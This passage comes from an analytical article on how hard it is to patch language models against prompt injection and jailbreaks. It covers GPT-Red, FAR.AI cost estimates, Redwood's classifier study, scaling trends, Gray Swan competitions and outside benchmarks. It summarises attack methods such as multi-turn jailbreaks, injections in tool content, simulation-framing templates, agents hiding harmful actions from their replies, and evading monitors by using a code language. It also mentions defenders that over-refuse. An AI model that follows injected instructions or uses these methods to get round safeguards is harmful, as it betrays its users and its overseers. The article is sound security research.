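| Human attacks from a public competition | Replay | 100%, after correcting one misgraded answer |
| New search by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Rerun | More than 96% of attempts |

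Some of the replayed attacks succeeded far more often than the attacks in the new search, which is surprising because in most of the earlier experiments a new search found weaknesses that a replay missed. The difference here probably comes from how the researchers chose the attacks. The top row consists of previously successful attacks, including the strongest ones they had, while the bottom row averages over every attempt in a new search, including the failures. Many of the strong attacks in the top row still worked, although errors in the labels and judging prevent any model from scoring 100% on some of these tests.

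The human attacks were an easier test. According to OpenAI's announcement, human attackers had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in only 13% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 84% for GPT-Red. GPT-5.6's perfect score on the human attacks covers only those people had already found, not those they might find by attacking GPT-5.6 itself.

The success rate below 4% is hard to compare with the 84% against GPT-5.1 because the 84% counts scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack, while the rate below 4% counts attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 46% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The true figure could be much lower, because a few easy scenarios might account for most of the successes. But GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new release, which is good evidence that OpenAI's later models are harder for it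 to break.

GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but OpenAI had not trained it further against the finished model. The result is closer to the second search in *Rainbow Teaming* than to the Go experiments, where researchers retrained the attackers against each new defender. Attackers that won few or no games before retraining often won most games afterwards, so the rate below 4% may be well under what a retrained GPT-Red could achieve. However, the test left out the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, which makes attacks easier than in practice.

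The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% shows that OpenAI can largely close a known family of attacks. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this family, and the tests used attacks from a run that specialised in it. But the comparison spans several releases, so other changes between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 may have contributed to the rise. GPT-5.6 also improved over a shorter period, failing a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections as the company's best model from four months earlier.

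GPT-5.6 is much better at resisting direct injections than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the figures OpenAI published in August. Against one version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded about 0.05% of the time and its indirect injections 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better against indirect injections, at 2.94%, which fits Shi and colleagues' observation that more capable models aren't automatically more robust. These rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a break-in during ordinary use.

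OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become more robust by refusing more or by becoming less capable. In its announcement, it reports that the model's general abilities were unaffected and attributes the gain to better resistance to malicious instructions. If so, GPT-5.6 avoided the severe over-refusal that R2D2 and the CHASE defender developed, perhaps because its training rewarded finishing the task.

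A more serious limitation is that related attackers were used for both training and much of the testing. GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks as well as prompt injections in general. The unseen datasets and domain change the task but not the attacker. The human attacks come from a different source, but they are old. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

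### Jailbreaks and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks that use images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a model's safety report) for versions released in August, gives some indication of the effect. Known prompt injections in connected services such as email never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but against jailbreakers that adapted over several messages, the new models did only about as well as their recent predecessors.

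This suggests that training against prompt injections did little to protect the model against jailbreaks. But the evidence is weak, because OpenAI tested these versions at their lowest reasoning setting, while Wallace and colleagues used one close to high. OpenAI was also still changing the jailbreak test, so it regards those results as provisional. The perfect score on known injections is also weak evidence of progress, because an earlier version of GPT-5.5 had already achieved it.

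OpenAI uses both training and safeguards around the model to stop jailbreaks. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes using automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks, then improving the safeguards around GPT-5.6 to cover them. These safeguards include classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model itself.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports the results. Astra refused at high rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also did better than earlier models against jailbreakers that adapted over several messages. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from those it trained against, so this is better evidence of general robustness than a test with GPT-Red would be. The test is also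 strict, because the defender fails if any one of a given number of attempts succeeds.

Astra's gains against prompt injection are larger still. In OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of attempts, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. OpenAI considers the direct test saturated, with almost no room left for improvement, and had already retired two older prompt injection tests for the same reason.

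The attack surface that this kind of attacker can reach must have shrunk considerably. But low success rates also make it harder for an attacker to learn. If each attempt independently has a 0.21% chance of success, about 97% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no successes. An attacker that gets no partial credit would then learn almost nothing from most groups, even if the defender had other serious weaknesses. Trying drafts before submitting an attack reduces this problem, but a saturated test still can't show whether the defender has become safe or the attacker is no longer good enough.

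Astra's improvement is not limited to GPT-Red's attacks. The security company Gray Swan replayed 1,810 selected attacks from its competitions and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement may come from those. Some attacks still succeed against Astra, despite its score of 99.79% on OpenAI's test.

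### Do the developers expect to solve it?

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI claims that repeated patching will eliminate prompt injection. Shi and colleagues write that, according to current academic consensus, vulnerability to adversarial inputs is "not fully solvable" by training alone. They cite *Adversarial Spheres*, among other works, though its theorem doesn't cover language models. They also make the more practical argument that nobody can list every possible attack. Training protects a model against known attacks, but its effect on unknown ones can't be quantified.

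They therefore want several layers of defence, including some that don't depend on the model resisting. They mention CaMeL, a system design that treats the model as an untrusted component, which would limit the damage even when an injection succeeds.

In its post about Atlas, OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts went further and called the risks "a feature not a bug". An agent is useful because it can act on what it reads, and an attacker exploits the same ability. BusinessGhana reported that Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, described reinforcement learning as one way to keep adapting to attackers, but not enough on its own.

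Wallace and colleagues are more optimistic about the loop, though they still describe robustness as "far from solved". They expect each more robust model to help train a better attacker, which will then help make the next model more robust. This plan assumes that stronger attackers will keep finding new exploits. They have so far, as OpenAI found new threats to its existing models when it trained the attackers more, and further training made the models more resistant to those threats too. OpenAI's stated goal for Atlas is to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly, which it could achieve even if some attacks always succeed.

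## What it costs to find the next exploit

OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect some prompt injections to always work. If they are right, attackers will still be able to succeed after every patch. It is more useful to measure how much work a successful attack takes, because few attackers will spend a month on one.

In the simplest case, every try has the same independent chance p of success. Let T be the expected number of tries. The attacker always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p ends up back at the start, so

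T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p.

At a success rate of 1% per try, finding an exploit takes 100 tries on average. At 0.01% it takes 10,000, which is a hundred times the effort if every try takes the same amount. On a chart of success rates, that fall is less than one percentage point and hardly visible. A fall from 60% to 30% is much easier to see but only doubles the effort.

The calculation fails when attackers learn from their failures. Suppose an exploit needs three features, and a random try gets each of them right one time in ten. An attacker who finds out only whether the whole attack worked needs 1,000 tries on average. One who can tell from the defender's replies which features are right can work on them one at a time, and needs about 30. If a patch makes each feature ten times less likely to be right by chance, the first attacker needs a thousand times as many tries, or a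 million, while the second needs only ten times as many, or about 300. Most of the attackers in the earlier experiments do some learning, and GPT-Red gains from repeated queries in this way.

The calculation also fails when attackers can reuse an exploit. If an exploit takes effort C to find and works on m goals, the effort per goal is C/m. If a patch makes the next exploit a hundred times harder to find, but that exploit works on a hundred times as many goals, the effort per goal stays the same. Once someone publishes an exploit, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

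### A price in dollars

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimated the cost of finding a reusable exploit. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it attacked four leading models under identical conditions. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it estimates that finding one on those models would cost more than $14,200.

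Each attack combined already public techniques from a list of more than 60. A program assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and experts guided another 500. The last two rows of the table apply the 1/p formula.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 |
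| Random attacks per jailbreak | 16 | 56 | None found |
| Expert-guided attacks per jailbreak | 1.3 | 2.2 | None found |

Expert guidance cut the number of tries by a factor of 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini, so the search effort depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. The $14,200 figure is only a rough limit, because a search of that size would still find nothing about 6% of the time if a jailbreak cost $5,000 on average. More importantly, the figure applies only to known techniques, which developers are most likely to have patched.

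### Minutes of human work

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early measurement of how much effort it takes to find an exploit before and after patching. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to screen a story-writing model's output and reject any sentence in which a character gets hurt. Contractors played the attacker by trying to write a continuation that contained an injury but that the classifier would accept.

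The classifier went through three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, the contractors wrote their attacks by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the attacks the contractors had found. In the third, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The table gives the average time to find one successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

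| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Training on nearly 19,000 extra snippets of text roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, with or without the tool. But the tool, a fairly simple improvement for attackers, cancelled most of that gain. Contractors who had it broke the trained classifier in 26 minutes, compared with the 20 minutes they had needed to break the original without it.

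Ordinary testing would not have revealed the gain or the remaining problem, because every version of the classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 snippets not written as attacks. Mistakes that are very rare in a random sample can still be easy to find when someone searches for them.

Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so the training had mostly left old weaknesses open rather than created new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten attacks per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found that attacks on the later classifiers tended to imply an injury instead of describing it. However, when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with the same tool, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. The table therefore shows how long those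 contractors took, and a more skilled attacker might have been faster.

### Computation on both sides

Human working time is a poor basis for predictions because it can't be increased a millionfold. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured attack and defence in computation instead. Most of the defenders were language models turned into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. These tasks have definite right answers, so the results don't depend on a judge. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

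The main attack was GCG, which optimises a string of gibberish. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model to create 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 examples from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

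Attack success also rises smoothly as the attacker uses more computation. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth as much computation as the model's original training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much computation as the original training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, but attackers could partly restore their success rate by searching for longer.

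To find out which side gains faster, Howe and colleagues asked how much the attacker has to spend to keep its success rate at 2% as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If D is the defender's computation and A the attacker's, the relationship is roughly

A = k × Dˢ,

where k and s are constants for a given model. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double its spending every time the defender did. Howe and colleagues found s below 1 at every model size they studied, which means that the attacker can keep up while increasing its spending more slowly. With an invented value of s = 0.5, the defender would have to spend 100 times as much to make the attack ten times as expensive.

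Repeated patching did increase the computation needed to find an exploit in these experiments, consistent with the rival prediction, but each further increase required a proportionally larger increase in the defender's computation. The balance changed with larger models, which needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, though more computation in total, and also took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues think the defence could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues to much larger models.

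Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. In judging film reviews, the smallest model was fooled almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

The value of s compares rates of growth, not total compute. The developer runs adversarial training once, while this attack repeats its search for every input. An attacker with a string that works on many inputs would need much less compute per input than these curves indicate.

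Howe and colleagues also moved the gibberish, which had always been at the end of the text during training. The larger models kept most of their robustness when it was 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably did when it was at the beginning. Moving the same kind of string is about the smallest change an attacker can make, so this result is good support for the nearness prediction, although they ran the beginning-of-text test only once because it took so much compute. They add that continuous adversarial training, which takes less compute, might change s in the defender's favour.

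### When the attacker is less capable than the defender

Attackers can also improve by using a better model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-defender pairs. The researchers first fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing, so that all would cooperate as attackers. The attackers then used four methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

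They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and converted each score q into odds, q/(1 − q). A score of 80%, for instance, gives odds of 4. Their median curve is equivalent to

odds of a successful attack = 0.45 × (attacker's odds / defender's odds)^1.73.

An attacker as capable as its defender therefore succeeds on about 31% of goals. The success rate is 60% if the attacker's odds on the test are twice the defender's, 12% if they are half, and less than 1% if they are a tenth.

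If this is right, a deployed model becomes easier to attack whenever someone releases a more capable open model that can serve as the attacker, even if the deployed model hasn't changed. The curve also implies that human red teamers, whose abilities stay the same, will succeed less often as models overtake them. A more capable judge helped the attacker choose its best prompt but hardly changed whether any of the 25 attempts worked, so an attacker who can try them all doesn't need an expensive judge.

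The forecast about people is the weakest part of the argument. Panfilov and colleagues represented a human attacker by an assumed test score of 89.8%, and they acknowledge that people reuse an exploit across goals, which their four methods don't fully capture. Special training can also make an attacker much better than its test score suggests. Four early Llama models were far more robust to attack than the curve predicts, probably because of their safety training, but later Llama models fit the curve.

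By contrast, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks from a public competition. The institute thinks robustness depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into defences. Both results may be correct, because the attacks differed. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers were all less capable than the newest defenders and had to invent their attacks during the test, while the competition's attacks came from people and had been selected beforehand.

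### Expert hours against deployed systems

The institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems, and by the time of that report it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. In its best-known comparison of how long jailbreaks take to find, its experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

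This is strong evidence that the later system was harder to break, but part of the factor of 40 is because the expert used a public vulnerability on the earlier system. The 10 minutes therefore don't include the time spent discovering it. On the later system, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. Fixing a public vulnerability is an improvement, but a developer can't gain another factor of 40 this way once attackers already have to develop new jailbreaks.

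The gains are also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, put the time needed to find an exploit at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also reported that some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up.

In newer tests on hacking requests, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent writes that OpenAI's July 2026 system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports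 universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of the institute's testing up to launch. Some took only hours, though the testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models on which FAR.AI's search found nothing, so a search using known techniques can fail on a model that experts can jailbreak within hours.

The six hours for hacking in 2026 and the seven hours for biology in 2025 don't show that progress has stopped, because the domains differ and biology was among the best defended. Establishing a trend would require repeated measurements in one domain, with the same access and equally skilled attackers. The institute has published only the one pair of measurements for biology.

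Expert hours also leave out computation. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how members of the red team, after a chatbot refused their requests, used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. Such tools can reduce expert hours but increase the number of queries, which a company can notice and block, so an attack that takes less expert time isn't always easier to carry out.

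### Trained models and added filters

The UK AI Security Institute tested complete systems, so the fortyfold increase does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The institute attributes the progress on biological misuse to safety training, separate programs that monitor conversations in real time, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Any of these could account for most of the increase.

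The differences between domains suggest that filters matter a great deal. The institute found that a single model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological requests than for others, and notes that developers may build a monitor for only one category of request. But safety training can also concentrate on one category, so this evidence is not conclusive. A clearer test would run the same search, with the same budget, against the old and new models with their filters on and off. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red come closer to isolating the effect of training, because they left out the safeguards around the model.

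How much a filter adds to an attacker's work depends on what the attacker can see. If one try in 100 gets past the model's training and one in 100 independently gets past the filter, an attacker who has to beat both at once needs 10,000 tries on average. About 200 tries may be enough if error messages reveal which of the two blocked an attack and the attacker can solve each problem separately and combine the solutions. The institute points out that an attacker and a capable model might also evade a weaker monitor by conversing in a language or code it doesn't understand.

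Developers can also train filters against attacks, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Their filter was so strict that it rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, yet readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones, because the story-writing model replaced each rejected sentence with another. Strictness does more harm in a chatbot, where the user may have only one way to ask a legitimate question.

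Neither kind of protection lasts once attackers have a model's weights. They can switch off the filters and use basic techniques to remove its refusal training with little effort. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers also can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

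## Tests by attackers from outside the loop

Each round of patching makes a developer's own attacker a less useful test, because the defender learns to resist the attacker's usual style as well as its specific exploits. Suppose an attacker always makes its request in a single message of fluent English. A defender trained on its output might resist nearly all such messages and still comply with someone who works up to the same request over ten messages. The attacker's success rate on a rerun would be close to zero, which is accurate for that attacker, but people could still break the model in minutes.

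Developers can check for this with attackers that had no part in the training, such as people, another company's models, or programs that hold longer conversations. These attackers must be free to adapt to the defence they are testing, which is the general lesson of Nasr and colleagues' work.

### People against single-message attacks

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study done at the data company Scale AI, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compared human attackers with automated ones. They tested four defences, including latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, each applied to the small open model Llama 3-8B. They left out defences that train against one particular attack, such as R2D2, so all four were meant to work against attacks in general.

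Six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, each tried to get harmful answers to 240 HarmBench requests with a single message. Experienced red teamers tried the same requests in ordinary conversations, with up to 30 minutes each. Up to three people worked on a request, and human reviewers and GPT-4o checked their successes.

The researchers could test three of the four defences with both people and programs. On those three, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all six programs combined. People also broke the fourth, a commercial defence called CYGNET, on 70.4% of requests, although the paper that introduced it had reported no successes for any automated attack. CYGNET had also done better than circuit breakers in automated tests, but people broke it more often, so a developer who relied on those tests would have chosen the defence that was weaker against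 people. A successful jailbreak took people 13 to 17 minutes on average.

The experiment changed two things at once, because the attackers were human and could send several messages. About 92% of their successful attacks took more than one message. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a fair contest between people and programs, because some of the programs, but none of the people, could read the model's weights, and because human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more.

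Later automated attacks can also use several messages. Plushcap summarises a 30-minute test of GPT-5.2 with a tool from the security company Promptfoo. The attack success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 61.0% with a single-message attack and 78.5% with a multi-message one. Most of the rise came with the single-message attack, which suggests that rewording mattered more than the length of the conversation. But Promptfoo was testing its own tool, on one model. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no comparable figures. The card for GPT-6 Astra does cover adaptive attacks over several messages.

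### Two competitions on AI agents

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack anonymised AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 1 in 29. Claude models were the most robust, but every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

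Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. These rates are not comparable with the 1 in 29 because a session can include several attempts. Newer and more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, most of them newer. All the attacks were indirect injections. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or on 3.2% of attempts.

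Every model failed against some attacks. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT models also did well. Capability again explained little of the difference between models, since Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same score on a test of scientific knowledge but different attack success rates.

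Gemini 2.5 Pro's last place is surprising, because Google DeepMind had adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 against this kind of attack. The training may still have helped, but no version without it took part for comparison. The training had used tools such as email, whereas participants did best when the agent operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. They succeeded on 16.2% of those attempts, compared with 8.9% when the agent called tools. The unfamiliar setting explains only part of the result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been the most vulnerable model even without the computer scenarios.

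Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, whereas every model in the 2025 competition failed in every scenario. This difference may overstate the progress, because Opus 4.5 faced only about 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 82,000 per model in 2025, and people might have broken it in more scenarios with a longer search. Attackers also had to hide the attack, which made success harder.

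For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. This shows that participants could keep breaking the models, but not that they kept finding new weaknesses. Running out of weaknesses should have slowed the growth if repeated attacks didn't count, but the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could add successes by changing one word in a working attack. One participant produced 63 nearly identical successes with a template that presents the agent's situation as a simulation. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models.

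People sometimes use the same methods as a developer's automated attacker. One such method, imitating the agent's own reasoning, was already common in the 2025 competition. In the later competition, it succeeded in 4.3% of about 13,900 attempts, the highest rate of any strategy. GPT-Red also found this family of attacks, and OpenAI then largely fixed the weakness. This is encouraging for automated red teaming, because a patch against GPT-Red's attacks also covered a method that people were using. However, the weakness had lasted through at least one new generation of models after it was known.

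### Which attacks carry over to other models

An attack that breaks a robust model usually also breaks weaker ones, while the reverse is much rarer. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44 to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

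Dziemian and colleagues think the attacks that succeed against robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that only strong attacks get past a robust model, whatever they exploit. Either way, attacks collected from weak models are an easy test for a strong one. A loop that trains its attacker only against weak defenders may have the same problem, because the attacker can succeed with tricks that a better defender already resists.

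*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks also transferred well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new release can therefore inherit weaknesses from the previous one. The organisers tested 19 models on 4,700 stored attacks from the 2025 competition. One attack per scenario broke most models in 20 to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke them in nearly all scenarios. This was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which nobody had attacked in the competition.

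Newer models sometimes do much better on such replays. In Dziemian and colleagues' collection, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours Gemini 3 Pro, because participants developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the collection has at most nine attacks per model in each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on that model, about 36% of the other attacks would still have worked on it.

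Gemini 3 Pro is therefore better at resisting old attacks, but nobody in the competition searched for new ones against it. Replays also miss some attacks that still work. Many stored attacks failed when the researchers sent them again to the model each attack had broken, even though nobody had patched it.

### Outside attacks on newer models

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that prompt injection success rates had been declining. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish more recent results on Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from its competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Claude Opus 5 system card's figures for the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

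| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |

The results for the two OpenAI models show why outside tests matter. GPT-5.6 did better than earlier models against GPT-Red and resisted every competition attack in OpenAI's replay, but on this benchmark GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5.

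This is the strongest sign so far that a deployed model's gains against the loop's own attacker may not carry over to other attackers. It suggests only that the latest step added little against outsiders. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also helped train GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's loop as a whole was useless against them. The figures also come from a competitor, which may have run OpenAI's models in settings that OpenAI would not have chosen.

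GPT-6 Astra improved against both kinds of attacker, scoring 8.5% in Gray Swan's test for OpenAI. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in that test and 20.0% in Anthropic's system card, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks or settings. Astra's figure therefore can't be added directly to the table above.

If attempts were independent, the outside figures would correspond to attack success rates of about 2.1% per attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% against Astra, so successful attacks became roughly 3.5 times rarer. By comparison, successful indirect injections by GPT-Red became about 18 times rarer. This rough calculation suggests that only part of the improvement carried over to attacks from people, and Astra's safeguards may explain some of what did.

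Claude models have improved in several tests from outside Anthropic. VentureBeat reported that Gray Swan's automated attacker, which can learn from a model's replies, succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 70% of coding tests and 85.7% of tests in which the model operated a computer. Against Opus 4.5, it succeeded about a seventh as often in the coding tests and never in the computer tests. But in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, people broke Opus 4.5 most often in computer use, on 1.1% of attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that people may still break a model in a setting where an adaptive attacker from another company never succeeded.

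According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks from another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The much lower rate after a hundred attempts suggests that failures were concentrated in some scenarios, while in others the model resisted every attempt.

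The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is an impressive result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations that users meet, it would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

### New searches, replays and safeguards

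The published tests differ in whether the attackers could adapt and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a test that met both conditions, in which the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The table compares this test with those in OpenAI's system card for Astra.

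| Model and test | Source of the attacks | New search or replay | Safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, fixed jailbreaks | OpenAI's attackers, one of them kept out of training | Replay | Off |
| Astra, jailbreaks over several messages | OpenAI's attackers, kept out of training | New search | Off |
| Astra, Gray Swan's prompt injections | People in public competitions | Replay | On |
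| GPT-5.5, cyber jailbreaks | UK AI Security Institute experts | New search | On |

In these tests of Astra, only OpenAI's own attackers could adapt, and the attacks from outsiders were old. OpenAI designed both the attackers and the defenses, even where it kept its attackers out of training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company also replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new searches with its latest attackers, and that outside testers took part in its jailbreak testing.

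Astra improved on jailbreaks as well as prompt injection. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic also separates different kinds of evidence. The table of contents of one of its system cards lists an external benchmark, tests with adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than without a system prompt. Testing the model without that prompt can therefore make the product look less safe than it is, and testing only the product can hide weaknesses that other companies will encounter when they build on the same model.

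Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker based on its own tests of many companies' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 prompt injections 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models did almost as well. The worst result was 94.3%, for an open model from Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google had the most vulnerable model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition but has the best results in the tracker, although the attacks and scenarios differ.

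A low score on one outside test doesn't guarantee a low score on another. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark produces successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark's scenarios involve long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and an attack can aim to steal data or install ransomware. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding failures, so its claim needs independent confirmation. But long tasks give an attacker more places to hide instructions than short ones do.

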